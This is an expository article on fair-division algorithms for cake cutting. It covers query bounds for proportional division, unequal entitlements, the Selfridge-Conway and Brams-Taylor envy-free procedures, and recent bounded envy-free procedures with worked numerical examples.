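The gap in the middle row is still open, except when agents' marks may be wrong by a constant factor. Edmonds and Pruhs showed that even a randomised procedure then needs on the order of n log n questions, although their proof lets agents answer evaluation queries exactly.

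### Counting only the cuts

Like most early work, Even and Paz's paper counted only the cuts. Robertson and Webb's book explains that too many cuts would leave a pile of crumbs, which nobody wants. But as Gasarch (2026) notes in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, a cut query need not lead to a physical cut, and Even and Paz's procedure makes only n−1 physical cuts.

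Edmonds and Pruhs see no reason why heirs dividing an estate should find it easier to evaluate a lot than to mark one off. But the two kinds of question differ in power. The proof of their randomised lower bound still works if agents answer evaluation queries exactly, but not if they answer cut queries exactly.

If evaluations are not counted, researchers know the minimum number of cuts for small groups. Three agents need 3 cuts and four agents need 4. For five agents, William Webb found a procedure that makes 6 cuts and proved that 5 are too few. For large groups, Even and Paz conjectured in 1984 that no deterministic procedure could use only a number of cuts proportional to n. Robertson and Webb went further in 1998 and wrote that they would bet against any substantial improvement on n log₂ n.

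The lower bounds on the total number of queries did not rule out a procedure that makes few cuts and many evaluations. Woeginger and Sgall showed that such a procedure exists for approximate shares. To give every agent at least 1 − 1/t of a fair share, for a whole number t, their procedure asks 2t agents for their halfway points, cuts at the median of the replies, asks everyone to value the left part, and divides the agents between the two parts accordingly. It makes at most 2t(n−1) cuts and n²/t evaluations. For half of a fair share, this is at most 4(n−1) cuts, which is fewer than n log₂ n from 16 agents upwards. For 99% of a fair share, the limit is 200(n−1) cuts, which is fewer than n log₂ n only with more than about 2^200 agents.

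In 2011 Edmonds and Pruhs asked whether a deterministic procedure could give exact shares with on the order of n cuts and n² evaluations. The Late-Early procedure, which Arndt and colleagues published in 2026, does this.

### Early and late marks

Arndt and colleagues had set out to prove the conjecture. They found that a procedure needs on the order of n log n cuts if it always asks for all the marks of one value, such as every agent's halfway point, before moving on to another. Both the last-diminisher procedure and Even and Paz's procedure work this way. The proof failed for procedures that ask one agent for many marks in a row, so they began looking for a procedure of that kind.

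An agent's j/n mark is early if it is among the j leftmost of all the agents' j/n marks, and late otherwise. A fixed order of the agents breaks ties. To find out whether a mark is early, the centre asks the agent for the mark and asks everyone else to value the cake up to that point. This takes one cut query, however many agents there are.

If an agent's j/n mark is late, at least j others have their j/n marks further left, so they value the part to the left of her mark at j/n or more. If her (j+1)/n mark is early, at least n−j−1 others value the part to its right at (n−j−1)/n or more. If both hold, she could take the piece between the two marks, and each side would have enough candidates. In Woeginger and Sgall's instances, the two sides have different candidates, so she can take her piece at once, each remaining agent has a definite side, and the procedure continues on each side.

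An outside agent has her j/n mark to the left of the piece and her (j+1)/n mark to the right of it, so she is a candidate for both sides. An inside agent has both marks within the piece, so she is a candidate for neither, since neither side is guaranteed to be enough for her. Arndt and colleagues noticed that whenever there is an inside agent, there is also an outside agent. The centre can therefore keep the inside agents together with the owner of the piece and use the outside agents to fill the remaining places.

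### A weaker condition for the smaller problems

Sending an outside agent to one side can break the abundance condition. Suppose Ann and Dan share a cake with Eve, who has the same valuation as Dan. Each agent marks the cake into thirds by their own valuation, Ann at 1/3 and 2/3, and Dan and Eve at 7/18 and 11/18. Eve comes before Dan in ties. Dan's and Eve's first marks are late because Ann's is further left, and their second marks are early because Ann's is further right.

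The centre cuts at 7/18 and gives Eve the left part, worth exactly 1/3 to her. Dan and Ann share [7/18,1]. Dan values it at 2/3, as the abundance condition requires, but Ann values it at only 11/18. They can still divide it fairly if Dan goes first. He takes [7/18,11/18], worth 1/3 to him, and leaves Ann [11/18,1], worth 7/18 to her. If Ann went first and took a slice worth 1/3 to her from the left end, Dan would be left with [13/18,1], worth only 1/6 to him.

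Arndt and colleagues call the weaker requirement the subsistence condition. Suppose that k agents share the stretch [c,d]. Some of them, here called full agents, value it at k/n or more. There must be at least one full agent, and there must be a point s in the stretch such that:

- each full agent values [c,s] at 1/n or more;
- each of the other agents values [s,d] at (k−1)/n or more.

Suppose the full agent whose mark for 1/n comes first takes the slice from the left end up to her mark. The slice ends at or before s, so it leaves everything to the right of s for the agents who aren't full. Each of the other full agents values the slice at 1/n or less. Every remaining agent therefore values what is left at (k−1)/n or more, and the abundance condition holds again. In the example, Dan is the only full agent and s is 11/18. At the start, everyone is a full agent and s is the right end of the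 cake.

### The two subproblems

In each round, the centre takes a group of k agents who satisfy the subsistence condition. It defines their marks from the right-hand end of the stretch, so that an agent's jth mark is the point with a value of (k−j)/n to its right. An agent on her own takes the whole stretch. Otherwise, the centre goes through the following steps:

1. It picks two full agents. If there is only one, she takes a slice worth 1/n from the left end and the others continue with the rest.
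2. If one of the two has the leftmost first mark in the group, she takes a slice worth 1/n from the left end. If one of them has the rightmost last mark, she takes a slice worth 1/n from the right end. In both cases, the others continue with the rest.
3. If neither can take a slice from an end, the centre searches for a number j such that at least one of the two has a late jth mark and both have early (j+1)th marks. Let p be the one whose jth mark is further right, and q the other. The centre cuts at p's jth mark.
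4. It sends j agents to the left, including q, and the other k−j to the right, including p.

In the last step, the centre assigns agents to sides by comparing each agent's jth and (j+1)th marks with p's. Agents with both marks further left go left, and those with both further right go right. Inside agents, whose two marks lie between p's, go right with p. The centre fills the remaining places on the left with outside agents, whose two marks enclose p's, and sends the rest of them right. There are always enough outside agents to fill these places because p's jth mark is late, meaning that at least j agents have their jth marks further left.

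The centre starts with two agents instead of one because the left part needs a full agent, and q is one. Everyone who goes left has her jth mark at or before the cut, so each full agent among them values the left part at j/n or more. The others have lost nothing at the left end, and the point s does not move.

On the right, p and the inside agents become the full agents, and s becomes p's (j+1)th mark. These full agents value the whole right part at (k−j)/n or more, and the stretch between the cut and s at 1/n or more. Every other agent on the right has her (j+1)th mark at or beyond s, so she values the part right of s at (k−j−1)/n or more. Both groups therefore satisfy the subsistence condition.

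### What the search costs

Testing whether a mark is early takes one cut query and up to 2k−2 evaluations. The centre first tests numbers close to both ends, at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts halving only when it has found the right range. The number of cut queries is then of order log min(j, k−j), so an uneven split takes few of them. Halving from the start would take on the order of log k tests in every round, and if each round removed only one agent from the group, the total would again be of order n log n.

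Let C(n) be the largest number of cut queries that n agents can require. Then, for some constant b,

C(n) ≤ C(j) + C(n−j) + b·log min(j, n−j),

where j is whichever split is worst. (For the most uneven splits, the last term should be a constant and not 0.) Arndt and colleagues show by induction that C(n) is at most an − a·log n − a for some constant a. The terms subtracted from an pay for the searches. After a split, the procedure subtracts a·log j + a·log(n−j) in place of a·log n, and the increase is about a·log min(j, n−j), which covers the cost of the search if a is large enough. An even split is expensive, but few rounds have large groups to split evenly.

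The number of evaluations follows the same pattern, but each search takes n times as many, and the total is of order n². The worst case occurs when the procedure removes one agent at a time and all the others evaluate her marks.

Late-Early therefore asks more questions in total than Even and Paz's procedure, which is the better choice if cuts and evaluations count equally. Arndt and colleagues ask whether a procedure could use on the order of n cuts and n log n evaluations, which would match the best possible result for both. In August 2026 Nisarg Shah announced a deterministic procedure that comes close, which he found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. For any fixed ε > 0, the procedure makes on the order of n cuts and n^(1+ε) evaluations. The proof was not yet public in October, because Shah wanted to make the manuscript easier to read first.

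### Unequal entitlements

Sometimes agents are entitled to different amounts, as when one heir should get three fifths of an estate and two others a fifth each. These entitlements can be written as whole numbers, here 3, 1 and 1, with sum D = 5. The simplest method replaces an agent entitled to three parts with three copies of herself and runs Even and Paz's procedure for D agents, but the number of questions then grows with D. In *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares*, Cseh and Fleiner (2017) give a procedure that needs at most 2(n−1)·log₂ D questions for n agents, with the logarithm rounded up, and prove that the order of n log D is the best possible. For three agents with D = 1,000, this is at most 40 questions instead of 9,976.

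Suppose Ann is entitled to 3/5 of the cake and Bob and Carol to 1/5 each. Cseh and Fleiner's procedure asks each of them to mark the point where the cake to its left is worth 2/5 to them, the closest to half that whole fifths allow. Bob marks 4/15, Ann 2/5 and Carol 3/5. The centre adds up their entitlements from left to right until the sum reaches 2/5. Bob's 1/5 is too little and adding Ann's 3/5 passes 2/5, so the centre cuts at Ann's mark. Ann then shares the left piece with Bob, where each is entitled to half, and the right piece with Carol, where Ann is entitled to 2/3 and Carol to 1/3. After nine questions, Bob has [0,1/5], Ann [1/5,4/5] and Carol [4/5,1]. Ann values her share at exactly 3/5, and Bob and Carol value theirs at 3/10 each.

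Ann's share happened to be connected, but no procedure can guarantee connected shares when entitlements are unequal. If Ann is entitled to 2/3 of a cake and Dan to 1/3, a single cut can't satisfy both. Ann needs at least [0,2/3] or [1/3,1], and either leaves Dan an end piece worth at most 1/4 to him. He has to get a piece from the middle, such as [7/18,11/18], with Ann taking both ends. *Fairer than Fair* (Jankó, Joó and colleagues, 2026) characterises the cases in which every agent can have a connected piece worth strictly more than her entitlement. Whole numbers can't represent irrational entitlements exactly, but Cseh and Fleiner show how to reduce that problem to one with whole numbers.

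## Envy-free division for three agents, and the idea of domination

The last-diminisher procedure and Even and Paz's procedure can both leave an agent envious, because the others go on to divide cake that she can no longer mark or trim. Brams and Taylor (1996) note in *Envy-free procedures for n = 3 and n = 4* that none of the proportional procedures for more than two people prevents such envy.

George Gamow and Marvin Stern asked in 1958 for a finite procedure that prevents envy. Around 1960 John Selfridge found one for three agents, and John Conway later found the same one independently, though neither published it. Unlike Stromquist's moving-knife procedure, it needs only ordinary questions, but it may give an agent two separate pieces.

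### Cut, trim and choose

The agents first divide most of the cake in five steps:

1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. If Bob thinks one piece is better than both of the others, he trims it until it ties with the next best, and the centre sets the trimmings aside. Otherwise he trims nothing.
3. Carol takes the piece she likes best.
4. Bob takes one of the other two. If he trimmed a piece and Carol didn't take it, he must take that one.
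5. Ann takes the last piece.

In the running example, Ann cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. Bob values the left piece at 1/2 and the middle one at 1/3, so he trims [0,1/9], worth 1/6 to him, off the left piece. Carol takes [2/3,1]. Bob must then take [1/9,1/3], and Ann gets the middle piece. The table gives each agent's values in eighteenths of the cake's value.

| Agent | Bob's piece [1/9,1/3] | Ann's piece [1/3,2/3] | Carol's piece [2/3,1] | Trimmings [0,1/9] |
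|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Bob | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Carol | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

Nobody envies anybody so far. Carol chose first. Bob had two pieces tied for best, and Carol could take only one of them. Ann has an untrimmed piece, which she values at a third, and she values no other piece more.

Ann needs the rule in step 4 because Bob values the trimmed piece and the middle one equally, so without the rule he could take the middle one. Ann would then get the trimmed piece, [1/9,1/3], which is worth 2/9 to her, and she would envy both of the others.

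### Sharing the trimmings

If Bob trimmed nothing, the division is complete. Otherwise either Bob or Carol now holds the trimmed piece, and the other cuts the trimmings into three parts that he or she values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece chooses a part first, Ann chooses next, and the agent who cut the trimmings takes the last part.

Bob holds the trimmed piece in the example, so Carol cuts the trimmings at 1/27 and 2/27. All three agents have a constant density on [0,1/9], so each values the three parts equally. Bob takes the first, Ann the second and Carol the third. The next table gives their values for the complete shares, in units of 1/54.

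| Agent | Ann's share: [1/27,2/27] and [1/3,2/3] | Bob's share: [0,1/27] and [1/9,1/3] | Carol's share: [2/27,1/9] and [2/3,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Bob | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Carol | 19 | 7 | 28 |

Ann values her own share at 10/27, Bob values his at 7/18 and Carol values hers at 14/27. Ann values Carol's share as much as her own, and Bob values Ann's share as much as his. In the other four comparisons, the agent strictly prefers their own share, so no agent envies another.

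The procedure makes at most five cuts: two by Ann, one by Bob and two in the trimmings. Gasarch, in *Envy-Free Discrete Protocols*, believes it is an open question whether four could be enough. Amanatidis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*, count at most 14 queries. Ann's cuts take two queries. Bob needs two evaluations to compare her pieces and one cut query to trim. Carol needs three evaluations to value all four parts of the cake. Dividing the trimmings takes two cut queries, and the first two agents to choose need two evaluations each.

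### One honest agent and two liars

Selfridge and Conway's procedure is bounded, so by the general proof for query procedures, it protects an honest agent from the others' lies. How it protects her depends on her role.

If Ann is honest, she envies neither Bob nor Carol, however they play. Bob may trim any one piece by any amount, and Carol may take a piece she doesn't want, but one of them always ends up with the trimmed piece. Ann therefore gets an untrimmed piece, worth exactly a third to her. The trimmed piece and all the trimmings together are worth a third to Ann, so by her valuation whoever holds the trimmed piece can't end up with more than that. The other agent holds an untrimmed piece, also worth a third to Ann, and chooses a part of the trimmings after she does.

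Bob and Carol can keep Ann's share close to a third if they collude. Suppose Bob trims [0,1/4] off the left piece, Carol takes the right piece, and Carol then cuts the trimmings into one very large part and two slivers. Bob takes the large part. Ann ends up with a third and a sliver, and she values Bob's total share at just under a third.

Suppose Bob is the honest one. However unevenly Ann cuts, his trim leaves two pieces tied for best in his view. If Carol takes one of them, he gets the other, and if she takes neither, he takes the trimmed one, as the rule requires. So he does not envy anyone's piece. He then either chooses first from the trimmings or cuts them into three parts he values equally, so he does not envy anyone's part of the trimmings either. Because values add up, he does not envy anyone's complete share.

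Suppose Ann cuts at 9/10 and 19/20. Bob values the pieces at 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, so he trims the first until it is worth 0.025 to him. Almost all the cake is now in the trimmings, and he is guaranteed not to envy anyone's share of those.

Carol's case is simpler because she chooses first among the three pieces, however badly Ann cut them and Bob trimmed them. When the trimmings are divided, she either cuts or chooses first.

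### Domination

Bob and Carol envy nobody in either stage, but Ann may well prefer Bob's part of the trimmings to her own. She still doesn't envy his complete share, because she values her first-stage piece above his by enough to make up for any part of the trimmings he might take.

Suppose the agents hold shares X₁, …, Xₙ and there is a residue R, the part of the cake not yet allocated. Agent i dominates agent j if

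Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ) + Vᵢ(R).

In other words, i would not envy j even if j received the whole residue R. Brams and Taylor call this an irrevocable advantage. It lasts because j can later receive at most R, all of which the inequality already includes in j's share, while i's share can only grow.

In the example, before the agents divide the trimmings, Ann dominates Bob because, in the units of the first table, she values her own piece at 6, his at 4 and the trimmings at 2. She does not dominate Carol, whose piece she values at 6, because Carol's piece and the trimmings together would be worth 8 to her. Whatever the agents' tastes, an honest cutter dominates the holder of the trimmed piece, because that piece and the trimmings together make up one of her original thirds.

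Other dominations depend on the valuations. Carol values her own piece at 9, Bob's piece plus the trimmings at 3, and Ann's piece plus the trimmings at 7, so she dominates both of them. Since Ann and Carol both dominate Bob, the centre could give him all the trimmings and nobody would envy him. Bob would then have [0,1/3], worth 1/2 to him, instead of the 7/18 he gets from the full procedure. Ann would have 1/3 instead of 10/27, and Carol 1/2 instead of 14/27.

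Domination can also remove an agent from the problem. Aziz and Mackenzie (2015), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*, begin with a procedure for three agents in which Ann cuts the cake, and then the trimmings, into three pieces she values equally. If Bob and Carol prefer different pieces, each takes a whole one. If they prefer the same piece, one of them takes a trimmed version of it, and Ann then dominates that agent. Once she dominates both, she will not envy either of them however the rest is divided, so Bob and Carol share it by cut-and-choose. If the same agent takes the trimmed piece both times, Bob and Carol exchange their pieces from one of the two rounds. That agent loses some value in the exchange, but a surplus from the other round covers the loss.

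### A fourth agent and an extra piece

Macmillan explains why the obvious extension to four agents fails. Ann cuts four pieces she values equally, Bob and then Carol trim, and Dan chooses first, followed by Carol, Bob and Ann. Carol needs two pieces tied for best, because Dan may take one. Bob needs three, because Dan may take one and Carol may trim another. So Bob may have to trim two pieces and Carol a third. If Dan then takes the only whole piece, Ann has to take a trimmed one and envies him.

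Steven Brams, a political scientist, came across the problem in a magazine column in 1992. According to Discover, he found the first stage of Selfridge and Conway's procedure without knowing of their work, and thought of repeating it on the trimmings until only crumbs remained. He couldn't make even one round work for four people, so he telephoned Alan Taylor. While supervising an exam, Taylor thought of having Ann cut one extra piece, which was the missing idea.

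With four agents, Ann cuts five equal pieces. Bob trims at most two to make a three-way tie for best, and Carol trims at most one to make a two-way tie for best. Dan, Carol, Bob and Ann then choose in that order, and anyone who trimmed pieces must take one of them if any remain. At least one untrimmed piece always remains for Ann. With n agents, Ann needs to cut 2^(n−2) + 1 pieces, which is 9 for five agents and more than a million for 22.

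The residue now consists of the trimmings and the fifth piece. Ann believes she has a fifth of the cake, so she values the residue at 4/5 or less. Bob, however, might value it at nearly the whole cake. The agents therefore take turns as cutter, each cutting what the last round left, and after four rounds everyone values the residue at 4/5 or less of the original cake. After m cycles of four rounds, nobody values it at more than (4/5)^m of the cake. To bring the residue below 1% for everyone, 21 cycles (84 rounds) are enough, and 62 cycles (248 rounds) are enough to bring it below a millionth.

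In this way the agents can get as close to a complete division as they like, but they may never reach one. *An Envy-Free Cake Division Protocol* (Brams and Taylor, 1995) gave the first envy-free procedure that always finishes for any number of agents.

### Turning disagreement into domination

Brams and Taylor's procedure makes pairs of agents dominate each other until the residue is easy to give away. In Gasarch's version for four agents, Ann first cuts the cake into twelve pieces that she values equally. Each of the others then reports whether they also value the pieces equally. If they all do, each agent takes three pieces and the procedure ends.

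Suppose instead that Bob thinks one piece, P, is worth more than another, Q. Ann and Bob can use this disagreement to dominate each other:

1. Bob cuts P into equal parts, so many that he would still prefer P to Q if any one part moved from P to Q. Ann moves the part she values most. She now prefers Q, and Bob still prefers P.
2. Ann cuts P into m equal parts and Q into m equal parts, where Bob has named a large enough m. From these parts the two of them obtain three small pieces of P and three of Q. Ann values the three pieces of Q equally and prefers them to all three pieces of P. Bob values the three pieces of P equally and prefers them to all three pieces of Q.
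3. Carol trims at most one of the six pieces, so that two tie for best in her view. Dan takes a piece. Carol takes one next, and it must be the trimmed one if it is still there. Bob takes an untrimmed piece of P and Ann an untrimmed piece of Q.
4. The four agents divide everything else by the method with five pieces, and stop when the residue is small enough.

In step 2, Bob usually takes his three favourite parts of P, trims the best two to match the third, and uses them with his three least favourite parts of Q. This fails if his third favourite part of P is worth no more to him than one of those parts of Q. Given how large m is, his favourite part of P must then be worth more than three times as much to him as any of those parts of Q, so he cuts it into three pieces of equal value to him and uses those instead.

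Step 3 needs three pieces from each side so that an untrimmed piece of P is left for Bob even if Dan and Carol both take pieces of P, one of them trimmed. Nobody envies anyone at this point. Ann prefers her piece of Q to Bob's piece of P by some amount a, and Bob prefers his piece to hers by some amount b.

The rounds in step 4 never make anyone envious, so they cannot reduce either lead. Once Ann values the residue at less than a and Bob values it at less than b, each dominates the other.

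The procedure then starts again on the residue, with Ann cutting it into twelve pieces. If every agent who thinks the pieces are unequal dominates every agent who thinks they are equal, the agents who think they are equal share the pieces equally among themselves, and the procedure ends. The others don't envy them, because they dominate them. Otherwise, some agent who sees a difference is not yet in mutual domination with some agent who doesn't, and the procedure deals with that pair next. Ann cuts twelve pieces because twelve is divisible by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so any number of agents from one to four can share them equally.

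Four agents form six pairs. Once the two agents in each of five pairs dominate each other, some agent belongs to three of those pairs. The other three agents all dominate her, so she can take the whole residue without any of them envying her.

### Why no limit depends on n alone

The number of agents limits how many pairs there are, but it doesn't limit the work needed for each pair. In step 1, let Bob value P at p and Q at q, and let him cut P into k equal parts. Moving one part leaves P worth p − p/k to him and raises Q to q + p/k. He still prefers P only if

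k > 2p/(p−q).

He has to cut more parts when the disagreement is smaller. In the running example, Bob values pieces from the left half of the cake at 1/8 each and pieces from the right half at 1/24 each, so k must be more than 3. If his density were 1+δ on the left half and 1−δ on the right, the condition would be k > 1 + 1/δ.

| δ | Parts Bob must cut in step 1 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 12 |
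| 1/1,000 | 1,002 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,002 |

Every row has four agents. If δ is exactly 0 and the other agents share Ann's tastes, the procedure ends after the first round of replies, but if δ is tiny and positive, it may take millions of questions. The later steps add to the total. As the disagreement shrinks, m in step 2 also grows and the leads a and b shrink, so step 4 needs more rounds.

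The procedure is therefore finite but unbounded. Brams and Taylor (2011) explain in *Envy-free procedures for arbitrary n* that nobody can specify the number of stages without knowing the agents' preferences. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016) gave the first bounded procedure that works for every n in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents*.

Nobody can name a limit on the number of cuts at the start, but the centre can name one for each pair of agents once it has heard that pair's replies. *Which Unbounded Protocol for Envy Free Cake Cutting is Better?* (2015) uses this to compare unbounded procedures. It uses ω, the symbol for the first infinite ordinal, to represent a number of cuts that can be named only partway through. Brams and Taylor's procedure needs at most 5ω + 11 cuts for four agents. The 11 cuts make Ann's twelve pieces, and the 5ω represents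 five numbers that can be named only after agents reply. For ten agents, there are 41 such numbers. The procedures that Robertson and Webb published in 1997 and Oleg Pikhurko in 2000 need only 17 for ten agents, but they are also unbounded.

Brams and Taylor's procedure ends even if agents lie, whereas lies can make some unbounded procedures run for ever. Before each stage, the centre uses a finite list of replies to calculate how many cuts the stage needs, and this number is finite however misleading the replies are. A liar can make the procedure very long by pretending to disagree with Ann by a tiny amount, but an honest agent still envies nobody.

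## Envy-free division for any number of agents

Brams and Taylor's procedure always ends, but it has no fixed limit on how long it takes. For twenty years nobody knew whether a bounded procedure could work for every n. In 1990, Gasarch and two others in the then tiny field thought none existed, and the two others tried to prove it. Aziz and Mackenzie found one in 2016, but its limit was far too large for practical use. Between September and December 2026, several groups reduced the limit to the order of n³ queries, the lowest possible order for a deterministic procedure. Many surveys and encyclopedia pages still give the old bounds.

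### The common plan

All the bounded procedures maintain an envy-free division of part of the cake and extend it from the residue. Adding an envy-free division of some of the residue creates no envy, but each such step tends to leave a remainder, and the centre must allocate the last of that too.

The procedure uses domination, where one agent would not envy another even if the other received the whole residue, the part of the cake not yet allocated. The centre looks for a group of agents such that everyone outside the group dominates everyone inside it. The outsiders leave with the shares they have, and the group starts the procedure again on the residue. The members don't envy the outsiders, because the members' own shares can only grow. Each restart involves fewer agents, and when two are left they use cut-and-choose.

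An agent who values her own share above another agent's will dominate that agent once the residue is small enough. Aziz and Mackenzie shrink the residue with a subroutine they call Core. One agent, the cutter, divides the residue into n pieces that she values equally. Core gives a whole piece each to the cutter and at least one other agent, and it leaves nobody envious. The cutter then values what remains at no more than (n−2)/n of the previous residue, which is half when there are four agents.

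### Why tiny preferences were costly

Suppose four agents share a cake and Ann's lead over Bob is a thousandth of what the residue is worth to her. Ten calls to Core with Ann as cutter reduce the residue to less than her lead, and she then dominates Bob. A lead of a millionth of the residue may require 20 calls, and a lead of 10⁻³⁰ may require 100. Leads can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of calls is enough for every valuation.

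The bounded procedures avoid this by treating a tiny lead as near-indifference. If Ann barely prefers her piece to Bob's, she will swap with him as long as the centre adds a sliver of cake to his piece. The centre can then rearrange pieces that some agents value almost equally and others don't. If Bob is nearly indifferent too, and Carol values Ann's piece much less than Bob's, the swap gives Carol a large lead over Bob.

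*Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) makes this precise by comparing each lead with the residue. A limited number of Core calls can shrink the residue below a large lead, and a little extra cake can make up for a small one. When a lead is in between, the centre shrinks the residue until the lead counts as large, and the lead stays large from then on.

The rearrangements can conflict. The centre may need to give a certain piece to Ann to create one lead, and the same piece to Bob to create another. Aziz and Mackenzie avoided such conflicts by saving up to n^(n^(n^n)) partial divisions, so that each rearrangement could use a different one.

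### From a tower to a polynomial

Aziz and Mackenzie's limit on the total number of queries is a tower of six n's. With four agents, a tower of three 4's is about 10¹⁵⁴, and a tower of four has about 8 × 10¹⁵³ digits. In 2023 Georgy Sokolov modified the procedure and analysed its subroutines more precisely, lowering the limit to about n^(8n²), or roughly 10⁷⁷ for four agents.

Ye and Bai showed that the centre needs to save only polynomially many partial divisions. A saved division can help Ann gain a large lead over Bob if it contains a piece that Bob would accept and that Ann values much less than her own. If only a few saved divisions can help a particular pair, other rearrangements might use them all up. The centre therefore sets those few aside, never rearranges them, and deals with that pair in another way. It repeats this until there are enough suitable divisions for each remaining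 pair to have its own. Their limit is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n, and the exponential part comes entirely from Core and the trimming subroutine inside it.

Alexandros Psomas followed in October with *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, which has a short, elementary proof. Its limit, 2 to a power of order n log n, grows faster than Ye and Bai's, but Aziz's procedure is based on its organisation into rounds of trimming, reassignment and repair.

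*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave the first polynomial limit, also in October. Its procedure makes random choices and replaces the query-heavy subroutines with a method of compensating agents with cake. The idea comes from work on removing envy with money. Suppose Ann values two bundles at 3 and 2, and Bob values them at 5 and 1. If Bob gets the first bundle and Ann the second, Ann envies him. A payment of 2 to Ann removes her envy, because she then has 4 and values Bob's bundle at 3. Bob doesn't envy her either, because he has 5 and values her bundle and payment together at 3.

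Compensating an agent with cake is harder than with money, since a slice worth 2 to Ann may be worth 10 to Bob, who would then envy her. Mackenzie and Suzuki give each compensated agent cake worth exactly the right amount to that agent, and keep its value to the others within a small error. They find suitable slices by sampling random points of the cake.

In November Aziz gave a deterministic procedure with a polynomial limit. It finds the right trims by comparing many candidate solutions at once and using the median of their estimates. In December another paper established the exact order of growth.

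| Procedure | Limit on the number of queries | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016 | A tower of six n's | Deterministic |
| Sokolov, 2023 | About n^(8n²) | Deterministic |
| Ye and Bai, September 2026 | 2ⁿ times a polynomial | Deterministic |
| Psomas, October 2026 | 2 to a power of order n log n | Deterministic |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026 | Order n³⁰ on average, up to logarithmic factors | Randomised |
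| Aziz, November 2026 | Order n⁶ log n | Deterministic |
| Eleven contributors, December 2026 | Order n³ | Deterministic |

### A round of Aziz's procedure

Aziz's procedure keeps one envy-free partial division and repeats a round of four steps:

1. **Equal cutting.** The cutter divides the residue into n pieces she values equally. The centre then trims some of the pieces and gives each agent a different one, in a way that creates no envy. The trimmings become the new residue.
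2. **Test.** If everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders leave and the group starts again on the residue.
3. **Reassignment.** Otherwise the centre looks for an agent with a useful lead over someone she does not yet dominate. It may have to pass the newly allocated pieces round a cycle of agents to create one, at the price of a little envy.
4. **Repair.** The centre hands out almost all of the residue in a way that removes this envy and leaves the useful lead nearly intact. The lead is now larger than what remains, so it has become a domination.

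Every round that reaches the fourth step adds at least one domination and keeps the existing ones. With n agents, fewer than n² dominations are possible, so the rounds must end.

Aziz gives an example of these steps. Ann cuts the cake into thirds, and each agent's value is spread evenly within each third. Of two new agents, Fay values the thirds, from left to right, at 1, 2 and 4, and Gus values them at 1, 2 and 5, so both like the right third best. The agents use different scales, which makes no difference because each compares only their own values. The centre gives Ann the left third, Fay the middle third and Gus the right half of the right third.

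| Agent | Ann's piece: left third | Fay's piece: middle third | Gus's piece: last half of right third | Residue: first half of right third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fay | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gus | 1 | 2 | 5/2 | 5/2 |

Nobody envies anybody. Ann dominates Gus, because she values her share 1/2 more than his and values the whole residue at 1/2. No one else dominates anyone yet.

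### Certified trimming

In this procedure, a trim removes cake from the front of a piece and leaves the end, called a suffix. Trimming every piece down to nothing would prevent envy but allocate no cake, so the centre trims only as far as some tie justifies.

A division into suffixes is certified if it is envy-free and the agents can be listed in an order where each one receives either a whole piece or a suffix that someone earlier in the list values as highly as their own share. In the example, the order Ann, Fay, Gus works because Ann and Fay have whole pieces and Fay values Gus's suffix at 2, the same as her own piece. Gus could have received as little as the last two fifths of the right third without envying Fay, but that division would not be certified, because neither Ann nor Fay would value his suffix as highly as her own piece. If every agent gives every interval a positive value,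 all certified divisions of the same pieces leave the same suffix of each piece, and no envy-free division into suffixes leaves a longer one.

Certified divisions pass a counting test, which Aziz uses repeatedly. For any set of trimmed pieces, the agents who have a favourite in the set, including ties, outnumber the pieces. Each agent who holds one of the pieces has a favourite in the set, since she envies nobody. The first of these holders in the list has a trimmed piece, so someone earlier in the list values that piece as much as her own. This earlier agent holds a piece outside the set, so she is an additional agent with a favourite in it.

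At least one piece stays whole, because if all n were trimmed, the test would require n+1 agents. The cutter values a whole piece at exactly 1/n of what she divided and no suffix at more, so she gets exactly 1/n. Her lead over each other agent is her value for the cake trimmed off that agent's piece. These trimmings make up the new residue and come from the pieces of at most n−1 other agents, so her lead over at least one of them is at least 1/(n−1) of her value for the new residue.

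If every agent takes one turn as the cutter, each dividing what is left after the previous turn, the partial division is already proportional as well as envy-free. Before her own turn, an honest agent gets at least 1/n of what the centre hands out, since she envies nobody. When she cuts, she gets 1/n of what remains, so she gets at least 1/n of the whole cake in total.

### Reassigning the new pieces

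The cutter's lead is wasted if it is over someone she already dominates. Suppose Ann dominates Gus from an earlier round and now cuts the residue into three pieces that she values at 1 each. Fay and Gus both value these pieces at 1, 1 and 4. The centre gives Ann the first piece, Fay the second and Gus the last quarter of the third. Ann gains a lead over Gus but none over Fay.

But Fay and Gus value all three new pieces at exactly 1, so they can swap theirs without loss. Fay now has the quarter, which Ann values at 1/4, so Ann's lead over Fay is at least 3/4. The rest of the third piece, the new residue, is also worth 3/4 to Ann, so she dominates Fay. She still dominates Gus, because her earlier lead covered anything he could receive from the residue, so she can leave.

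Such ties are rare, and in general the centre has to accept small losses. It first looks for an agent who prefers her own new piece to that of someone she doesn't yet dominate, by more than a very small fraction of her value for the residue. If it finds one, it leaves the pieces where they are; otherwise, each agent is nearly indifferent between her own new piece and those of all the agents she doesn't dominate, so passing pieces between them causes only very small losses.

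The centre then uses the cutter's lead over h, an agent with a trimmed piece. Since the test found no dominated group, there is a chain of agents from the cutter to h in which no agent dominates the next. The centre calculates what each agent in the chain would lose by taking h's new piece instead of her own, as a fraction of her value for the residue. The cutter would lose at least 1/(n−1), and h would lose nothing.

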